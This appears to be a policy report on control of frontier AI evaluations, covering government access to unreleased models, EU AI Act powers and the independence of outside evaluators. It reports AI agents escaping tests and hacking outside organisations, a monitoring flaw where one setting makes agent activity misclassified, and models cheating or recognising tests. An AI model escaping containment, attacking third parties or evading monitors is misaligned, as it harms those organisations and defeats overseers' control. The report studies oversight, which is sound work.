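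Reports on joint projects tend to describe the leaders' work in most detail, so a missing record does not prove that nothing happened. The Canadian screening test shows how easily a coder can miss even published information. Adan and colleagues make the same point about missing records and rate the strength of the evidence for each one.

Members may also have agreed to specialise. Seah and colleagues write that the institutes split up the analysis of the hacking tests to use their resources efficiently. It would make sense for Kenya to concentrate on Swahili, which no other member was as well placed to handle, and leave the computing to a country that already had a working platform. Adan and colleagues accept that documents cannot show whether Kenya or Canada chose its role, but argue that the arrangement leaves a participant unable to act alone, whatever the reason for it. That fairly describes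 one exercise, but a country that chose to specialise has less reason to complain than one that asked for access and did not get it.

Kenya's national AI strategy gives a little evidence of what the country might want. Iluobe and Selvan rate the strategy's attention to safety as medium to high, and its listed concerns include the power of technology platforms and "data colonialism", the extraction of people's data by foreign organisations. A government with those worries probably cares who runs its tests, but we can't tell from the strategy what Kenya's institute asked for in 2025.

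Adan and colleagues also suggest that the automated judges performed worst for the participants with the least control over them, but add that this does not prove cause and effect. The judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The pattern itself is doubtful, because the Hindi team came from Singapore, which led the exercise and supplied the scoring guides. If control were enough to make the judges reliable, they should have done better in Hindi. A shortage of training data in these languages seems a likelier cause of the errors, although native speakers with more control might have found and fixed some of them sooner.

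The study's largest gap is that it does not compare African evaluators with independent evaluators in rich countries. Its twelve projects show that African evaluators often depend on others, but not how much more they do so than evaluators elsewhere. Many university groups in Europe and North America also rely on short grants and free credits. None of the eight projects with an African evaluator documented all the minimum conditions of AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, but the researchers note that few academic evaluations anywhere would. They plan to study evaluators in high-income countries next.

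### What would count as control

The study turns its questions into conditions for future joint exercises and applies them to Kenya's part in the agent exercise.

| Question | Condition | Kenya in the agent exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Design authority | Each participant leads at least one type of harm or group of tasks, including the scoring | Partly met: Kenya wrote tasks but did not lead a part of the exercise or set the scoring |
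| Infrastructure authority | Each participant gets model access and computing power directly | Not met: the tasks ran on Singapore's platform |
| Access | Participants have written terms that last several years | Not shown: the reports give no terms |
| Adequacy | Tasks reflect local risks, and organisers check automated judges in each language | Partly met: the tasks included local risks, but the judges were unreliable in Swahili |
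| Independence | Participants may publish separately and keep using the data and tools | Partly met: Kenyan staff were co-authors but had no documented right to rerun the tests |

These conditions are useful even to a reader who doubts the study's explanation of the gaps. Organisers could meet the condition on access by publishing the terms, which would also settle some of the questions that existing records leave open. Other conditions would require more resources. All twelve African projects ran on temporary resources, and none had dedicated computing power, a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years all at once. Kenya's institute comes closest, since it has the team and the mandate, according to the public record.

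A country also needs enough people to lead part of an exercise. The report on the agent exercise names 12 contributors from Singapore, 11 from Britain and four from Kenya. Four may be enough, because Japan co-led the multilingual exercise with five.

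## Who decides which governments may test an unreleased model?

Britain's AISI is much richer than Kenya's institute, but it too needs the developer's permission to test a closed model. In September 2026, Anthropic launched a new version of Mythos without giving AISI access.

In practice, the developer decides who may test an unreleased model, and the US government can delay or block that access. The European Union has had the legal power to demand access since August 2026, but by early December the European Commission had confirmed only that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information.

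### Three models called Mythos

News reports use "Mythos" for three different models, which makes the disputes hard to follow. In the table, ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Model | Launch | Government testers outside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | ENISA by 10 September, and probably AISI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | None as of September |

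AISI's access to Mythos 5 is the least certain entry. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* mentions an AISI blog post about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. But the article dates AISI's access to the model to April, when Mythos Preview was the only version, so IT Pro may have confused the two.

### April and May: Britain tests while Brussels negotiates

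AISI published its test results about a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Politico contacted officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about the model, and the BSI had not been able to test the model. The European Commission's AI Office was also in contact with Anthropic, but did not answer when asked whether it had access.

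Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, explained that the Act's binding duties did not apply to the model because Anthropic had not released it on the EU market. The Decoder put more weight on expertise, arguing that no EU body could work with developers at AISI's technical level. The AI Office had more than 125 staff but had struggled to fill important posts.

A lack of expertise can't be the whole explanation, because in May OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work. The Commission had not yet decided whether the AI Office, ENISA or one of its own departments would use it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission had by then met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without getting access. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier described "good exchanges" with the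 company but did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested the model. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic had refused anything.

Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May, after lobbying from the EU. The two sides then negotiated for months over the type and extent of that access, according to *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in Business Standard.

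### June: the United States restricts foreign access

In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some White House officials wanted the US government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release. An executive order of 2 June took a similar approach, setting up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government limited access before release and work with it to choose "trusted early-access partners". Officials use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covers. In its summary, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) emphasises that the order creates no compulsory licensing or approval.

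Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a compulsory power instead and issued an export control order covering Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a model of the same class that Anthropic had released to the public with extra safeguards. The order concerned foreign access, but Anthropic disabled both models for all users. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story, describes official concern that military intelligence users in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse such systems. The government also believed users could get around the models' safeguards, but Anthropic thought any such weakness was narrow.

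Two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to "trusted" US organisations. An unnamed source said there were more than 100 of them, including many of the largest US companies. On the same day, OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and giving the model only to a small group of partners whose details it had shared with the authorities. The government later lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, after the company tightened its safeguards and offered US officials more early access. It was still unclear whether foreign institutions could have Mythos.

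The restrictions are reasonable on security grounds, because Mythos 5 could help an attacker and each additional organisation with access adds a risk of leaks or misuse. When journalists asked the Commission in May how it would protect any model it received, Regnier gave no details. But the security argument applies to companies as well as governments, and under the June arrangement large US companies could use Mythos 5 more than two months before ENISA began testing it. Concern about China and Russia also isn't a reason to make an allied government's testers wait.

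By August, officials were working on a classified review of advanced models' hacking abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had seen a draft and sent joint comments, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The White House reportedly accepted their request to keep running comparison tests during development without government interference. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said officials had tried not to make the June order regulatory, CyberScoop reported.

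### September: AISI loses its place

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to give the model to AISI, although similar US organisations had received it. In a letter published later that month, AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, Bloomberg reported in a story reprinted by NDTV Profit.

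British officials told the Financial Times that they saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies. A Cabinet Office spokesperson was more careful in public, saying that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its public release the week before. The spokesperson also argued, of the risks, that "no country can tackle them alone".

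The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 but would not have access to Mythos 5.1. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts the delay in access from Mythos 5's release to selected partners in June, while Bloomberg counts it from Anthropic's offer in late May. Anthropic had already replaced Mythos 5 when ENISA began testing it. ENISA's findings could still help European organisations defend themselves, but they could not show what Mythos 5.1 was able to do.

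On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. The report relied on unnamed sources, and neither company replied when ITPro asked for confirmation. A senior US official, also unnamed, told Politico the reason was that "they're American companies" and said the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had gone on sale two days before the report. AISI could presumably use them as a customer by then, but it had lost the chance to test them before their release.

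This request alone does not seem to explain why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. The official's claim about every new model supports that explanation, but the reported request concerned the order of testing, and AISI had been able to test GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier. No organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 even after its launch. Either the US government placed stricter limits on that model or Anthropic made its own decision, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

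### October: Britain regains access

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that AISI was testing the latest models. According to The Telegraph, Narayan had lobbied for the change. He credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

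The announcement left some doubt about how much access Britain had regained. Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although the reported US request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. British ministers had also never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. When a journalist asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

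Later evidence shows that AISI regained early access to at least one company's models. On 1 December it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The model had gone on sale about two weeks before AISI published, so AISI must have received it by mid-November. AISI plans to run the test on other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), but the December results don't show whether it has early access to Anthropic's.

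AISI's results show what a government can gain from testing a model itself. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network, and expected to use it for several more months. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 of tokens. The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI places on its public products, so real attackers might face obstacles that the test left out. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still concluded that some British business networks could now be at risk, and urged organisations to review their defences immediately. AISI shared the results with the prime minister before publishing them.

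### Agreement, permission and law

A government outside the United States can get a US developer's unreleased model through a voluntary agreement or, in the EU, by using legal powers. Either way, it may also need the US government's permission.

| | Voluntary agreement | US government's permission | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer | US officials, who can restrict what the developer shares | The European Commission |
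| When testing can begin | Before release, if the developer agrees | After US officials have tested the model or lifted their restrictions | After release; lawyers dispute whether it can begin earlier |
| What happens if access is refused | The government can only negotiate | The foreign government can lobby Washington | The Commission can fine the developer and restrict the model in the EU |
| Example from 2026 | AISI and Mythos Preview | AISI's access in September and October | None yet confirmed |

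Britain's voluntary agreements have produced the most testing. Because developers are cooperating, AISI can start work before a release and sometimes gets versions without the usual safeguards. Developers may also want AISI's findings, since they have dealt with problems it found. But the agreements gave Britain no way to insist on access to Mythos 5.1, or even on an explanation.

The US government has a stronger position than any other government, although the White House presented its September action as a request, according to most reports. Bloomberg wrote that the administration "told" the companies to withhold models. The difference may have mattered little in practice, because Anthropic and OpenAI would have had good reason to treat a request as more than advice. Anthropic had seen in June that the government was willing to impose an export control order, and OpenAI had delayed a launch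 when officials asked it to.

The US government could still obstruct testing under EU law. If Washington barred a developer from sharing a model abroad and the Commission demanded access, the developer would have to break US or EU rules, or keep the model out of the EU, which could leave the Commission with no legal claim to test it. The Commission's power is therefore greatest over companies that want European customers.

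### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Every developer of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

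The AI Office's powers increase in stages, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can require a developer to provide documents and any other information needed to show that it is following the rules. Each request must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can then require the developer to correct problems and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU or have the developer withdraw it.

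Developers that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or, if their annual worldwide revenue is above €500 million, up to 3 per cent of that revenue. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". The Commission would not have to prove that the model had caused harm.

The EU's approach differs from AISI's early testing because developers have the duty to evaluate their own models. In July, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that advanced models "must be evaluated" before they reach the EU market (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). The AI Office doesn't routinely test each new model before release. It has the power to run its own tests, mainly for cases where the developer's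 information is inadequate.

The AI Office would also need enough experts to use that power well. By June it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises it on evaluation methods and can alert it to serious risks. The Commission plans to bring in specialist safety firms and to have more testing capacity of its own by 2027. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, thinks the law is strong enough but that the AI Office needs more resources and political support.

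Scarce resources also affect which risks the AI Office examines. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned that recent incidents could lead the office to focus only on hacking and loss of control and give too little attention to fundamental rights (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*).

Politics may limit the Commission as much as staffing does. After it fined Google $1 billion in July under a separate law on digital markets, Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned that the US administration could treat action under the AI Act as another attack on American business.

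### Does the law apply before release?

The Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. If so, the AI Office could ask about a model that nobody outside the company has used.

Some lawyers disagree because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as product legislation, built around events such as "placing on the market". On that reading, using the AI Office's powers on an unreleased model is much harder to justify.

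In October, a Commission official took a position between these two. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that duties begin with training. Perhaps a developer must assess risks from the start, but the Commission will act on a failure only once it has consequences in the EU. That would let the Commission investigate an escape, but would do little to help it examine the model beforehand.

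Under the Commission's guidelines, a company's internal use of a model can also count as placing it on the market if the company needs the model to provide a product or service in the EU, or if its use affects people's rights there. A developer that used an unreleased model to run a service in the EU might therefore be covered by the law.

The narrow reading would have made the Act nearly useless in the Mythos disputes. In April, Anthropic had not put Mythos Preview on the EU market, and the AI Office had no enforcement powers yet. By September the Office had those powers, but nobody outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. To demand either model, the Commission would have needed its broad interpretation or evidence that Anthropic was using the model internally for European services.

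### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while the article on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is probably more reliable, because Mätzler's firm represents model providers and saw the process first-hand.

The AI Office sent questions about safety to about ten developers of the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data to about 20 companies, Virkkunen said in an interview reported by TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*. Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. The safety questions covered how developers secure their models, arrange outside evaluations and monitor use after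 release. The AI Office also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work, so its requests could affect access for independent testers as well as for the Commission.

The August documents were titled "Simple request for information". According to the Mondaq article, a company can be fined for ignoring a request about a general-purpose model. For some other kinds of AI system, a company does not have to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer.

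In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their AI agents got out of tests and hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The AI Office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European organisations and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that each company had received two requests and that their replies arrived on 24 November. One of the two requests may have been the general one from August.

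These requests show an advantage of law over voluntary agreements. When the companies' first documents were inadequate, the AI Office could make a formal demand, whereas AISI could only note that it had not received Mythos 5.1. But the AI Office asked about past events, and its requests have not yet led to a confirmed test of either company's models. The process has also been slow. The Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about four months after the companies disclosed the incidents in July.

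On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month, or possibly in January. Unnamed sources in the story, which Mint reprinted as *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the AI Act's research exemption. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies, and it has not found that either company broke the law. Formal proceedings could lead to the first ruling on how far the exemption goes, and therefore on whether the AI Office can demand a model before its release.

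## Can outside evaluators be independent of the companies they test?

Private evaluators have none of the European Commission's legal powers. They need the developer's consent to test a closed model before its release, and the developer largely sets the terms. Some evaluators still choose their own methods, write their own conclusions and tell readers what terms they accepted. This gives them some independence, but the developer controls how much they see and whether they can test again.

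### How evaluators come to depend on developers

METR, which studies whether AI systems could escape human control, takes no payment for its assessments. It does accept free access and tokens from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The same page lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR worked with the developer on 12, all about OpenAI or Anthropic models. The other three were about DeepSeek and Qwen, open-weight Chinese models, which METR tested without the developers.

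SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money for other assessments. Many evaluators are small, and Tech Policy Press warns that this could make them directly dependent on money from the companies they assess. Commercial evaluators may also have other business with those companies. Scale AI, for example, supplies developers with data. University groups, such as the African teams that built AfroBench and Uhura, often rely on free credits that run out.

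Even a developer that requests no changes to a report can affect its results, because the access it grants determines which questions an evaluator can answer. In July and August 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine data about the infrastructure. They could study records of what the agents had done, but could not test what else the model might do.

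Time matters too. The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An evaluator with less time will usually find fewer problems, and a reader may take a short list as a sign of safety.

Developers often review a report before publication to check for confidential information. Even if they remove nothing else, the review could delay the report until after customers have chosen the model. An evaluator might also leave out a point it expects to spend weeks arguing about with the developer. Payment gives evaluators another reason to be cautious. An evaluator paid a fixed fee has no direct reason to prefer a good result, but it may still want the next contract.

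Charnock and colleagues mention contracts that would let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the findings come out. Such contracts can distort the public record even when every published report is accurate. Suppose outsiders evaluate ten models and find serious problems in three. If the developers of two of those three withdraw, the public will see eight reports, only one of them critical. The rate of serious problems will appear to be 12.5 per cent, when it was actually 30 per cent.

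Evaluators are unlikely to admit that such pressures changed a finding, but published terms at least show readers where the pressure could come from.

### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, released its first standard, AEF-1, in December 2025 at a launch event in San Diego hosted by the nonprofit lab Transluce (Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*). The standard's full title is "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations".

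Evaluators largely wrote their own standard. SecureBio helped develop it, and METR (2025) reports that its own staff contributed. Evaluators know from experience which restrictions damage a test, but they also have an interest in conditions they can meet. METR also helps AI companies develop their safety policies, which is useful but brings it closer to the companies it evaluates.

According to Adan and colleagues' summary, AEF-1 requires at least that evaluators can ask the model any questions they like, and ideally that they can examine its internal workings. Evaluators also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to work thoroughly, and control over the scope, the methods and how the findings are presented.

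SecureBio has published an account of how it meets the standard's main conditions. The table compares its practices with those in METR's (2026) test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June.

| AEF-1 condition | SecureBio's practice | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient access and resources | Tests a version close to the one going on sale, asks for another without safety filters, and reports any access that was inadequate | OpenAI provided the final model, a version without safeguards and the model's unedited reasoning |
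| Few conflicts of interest | Discloses its funding and accepts none that depends on the results | METR took no payment, though it accepts free access and tokens |
| Control over the analysis | Chooses its methods and writes its own public reports | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text |
| Openness about methods and results | Describes the tests, the tools, the model versions and the period of access | METR listed what OpenAI had provided and disclosed the terms |
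| Protection of sensitive information | Withholds dangerous material and trade secrets, and reports whether this affects its conclusions | METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement |

The clearest difference is whether the developer must approve the report. SecureBio shows its reports to developers so that they can identify confidential business information, but developers have no right to remove unfavourable findings. OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's whole post, which METR said was because it had received sensitive information. OpenAI may have changed nothing of substance, but readers cannot check. METR did warn them about the arrangement at the top of the post.

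In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for allowing more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. But OpenAI had the right to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol post a few months later, which suggests that those terms had not become standard, even at a company that had accepted them.

Evaluators can also make the developer's influence visible by publishing more than one draft. In May 2026, METR (2026) released both the original and the updated version of its review of an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research. An appendix described the differences, so readers could see how METR's opinion had changed. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic had given METR a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR tried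 to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence, so that readers would know which ones they couldn't check themselves.

The AEF-1 standard can help a reader judge a completed evaluation. But as Adan and colleagues point out, it presupposes an evaluator that already has enough access to be judged by it. An evaluator can adopt the standard on its own but can't make a developer provide the access it calls for.

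### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee, usually while working in its offices. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. The pilot uncovered several previously unknown weaknesses. In one, changing a single setting could make the system misclassify an agent's activity, making monitoring much less likely to cover it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider who could only send questions to a model would have had little chance of finding it.

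Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed the company to an ongoing arrangement. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise on 12 September, and by November OpenAI had agreed terms with four outside assessors.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that such assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A developer that refuses a request for information would have to explain why. The developer could remove sensitive material from a report, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and disclose whether the removed material affected its conclusions. These terms would address several weaknesses in METR's evaluations.

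Working inside a company for months could also make evaluators less willing to criticise it. Other industries restrict where inspectors can work afterwards. In the United States, for example, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar waiting period before evaluators can join a developer's competitors. They present it mainly as a way to protect trade secrets, but a ban on joining the developer itself would do more to keep evaluators independent.

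### The Network's guide for evaluators

The Network's July 2026 guide is also for third-party evaluators, particularly those that assess models for governments and businesses, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The guide covers how to run a test, whereas AEF-1 covers the conditions under which an evaluator works.

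It grew out of eight principles the members had agreed by February 2026, as the AI Security Institute reported. Besides the points on objectives, repeatability, uncertainty and language, members agreed that evaluators should decide whether to measure a model's best or typical performance. Evaluators should also check the quality of their work even when money is short, describe each evaluation separately, and write the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them. Members could not agree on how flexible a report template should be.

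To apply these principles, the guide advises evaluators to inspect a benchmark's questions after choosing it and check that it is hard enough to distinguish between the best models. They should start with small trial runs, repeat each question several times, and record whether the model's safeguards were on. They should keep full logs and read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or recognised the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators settle their plan before they start work on the model.

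Some of these steps protect independence indirectly. An evaluator that has recorded its plan in advance will find it harder to drop an awkward test, whether by its own choice or at a developer's request. Full logs let a second evaluator check the first one's conclusions.

But the guide has no section on access, funding or the right to publish. It advises evaluators working for private firms to consider the client's business objectives, such as whether it matters more for a hiring tool to avoid missing good candidates or to filter out weak ones. This advice makes sense when the client is buying a model. If the client built the model, an evaluator also needs rules about whose objectives come first, and AEF-1 is more useful for that.

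The guide also leaves out red-teaming, most issues specific to AI agents, and studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous things. These are central to the work of groups like METR and SecureBio. The AI Security Institute announced at the launch in Seoul that the Network plans to cover agents next.

### Testing without permission

Researchers can avoid a developer's contract by using its public product, but the terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which red-teamers have to make. The company may suspend a researcher's account, which can end a project that compares models over time. Researchers also worry about being sued under laws against computer misuse and bypassing digital locks, so they may avoid the most revealing tests even if no company has ever threatened to sue.

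In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" for AI evaluation, in which developers would promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research and would protect the researchers from losing their accounts. Researchers who lost access to the model would gain little from a promise not to sue. Stanford HAI reported that experts again called for legal protection for outside testers at the October 2024 workshop where Rumman Chowdhury criticised companies for grading themselves.

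In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress, on the Copyright Office's advice, declined to exempt research into the trustworthiness of AI from the ban on bypassing digital locks. The Copyright Office thought the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their platforms, which an exemption would not have changed. That reasoning supports the part of the safe-harbour proposal that asks companies to leave researchers' accounts open, because only the companies can promise that.

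The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies that sign it agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing users' private data. This comes close to a safe harbour for the evaluators it covers, but researchers who test without applying for access may not be protected.

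Developers have done more for the evaluators they invite than for others. Embedded assessors will see far more than Longpre and colleagues asked for, but only a few organisations will get that access, and each company decides which ones. A safe harbour would let people test models without needing a developer's invitation.

### When EU rules require an outside evaluation

Developers' own policies give them wide discretion over whether to use outside evaluators. Anthropic says that external parties will take part in evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises independent tests "when available and feasible". The EU code is stricter, requiring companies that sign its safety chapter to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their most advanced models for large-scale risks, in addition to the companies' own tests.

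The code lets a developer do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer starts looking early, for example with a public call, and still can't find anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

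The second exception could matter a lot because few organisations can do this work. Embedded assessments will take up more of their staff, and Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators may have to move people away from tests of unreleased models. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could also define "qualified" narrowly, although it would have to defend that definition to the AI Office. The code also doesn't explain in practical terms what counts as appropriate access, so a developer and an evaluator could disagree about whether an evaluation was good enough.

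The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed draft EU rules that would let the European Commission, in its own evaluations, demand a model's weights and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The draft would not give private evaluators this right.

In the United States, Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply with the law, which also requires them to publish a safety framework. The auditor checks whether the company kept its commitments, and could do so without testing a model for dangerous abilities.

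### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also rely on a company's employees to explain how its systems work. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research had to ask OpenAI how it had put together the data they were analysing, and requested a fuller set of transcripts. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

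OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It described a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In a longer statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went beyond what the three had described in public and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

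The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was actually fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor how its AI agents reason.

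Balesni said he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking company secrets. He denies this in a post that appears in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, he was careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang warned that employees who work closely with outside safety groups could be next.

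The public evidence does not settle the dispute. OpenAI did not say what information the three had mishandled, so outsiders can't judge whether the breach was serious. Both accounts could also be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to METR can still break a rule about what to share, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against its critics.

The researchers also feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with outside auditors, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. OpenAI said it was still committed to that work, and its November agreement with four assessors supports this. The effect on remaining staff is harder to observe. Employees who believe Korbak lost his job for talking to METR may give evaluators shorter answers and volunteer less, and the evaluators may never learn what they missed.

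### The developers' case for limits

Developers have secrets worth protecting. An evaluator in their offices might overhear a conversation about an unrelated project, or learn how engineers solve a problem that a competitor has not yet solved. Charnock and colleagues think embedded assessments may pose a greater risk to trade secrets than remote ones. Developers can reduce this risk by supervising evaluators, giving them company computers and keeping them away from other teams.

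The security concern is more serious, because a leak could harm people outside the company. If an attacker stole a remote evaluator's login details, they might be able to copy the model or remove its safeguards. Working on site reduces this danger because the evaluator doesn't need to connect over the internet. RUSI, a British defence research institute, has classified the risks of different kinds of outside access and proposed controls for them (RUSI, 2026). It discloses that Google supported the project and states that the paper's views are not necessarily Google's. Developers' money therefore helps pay for research on access to their models as well as for some of the evaluations.

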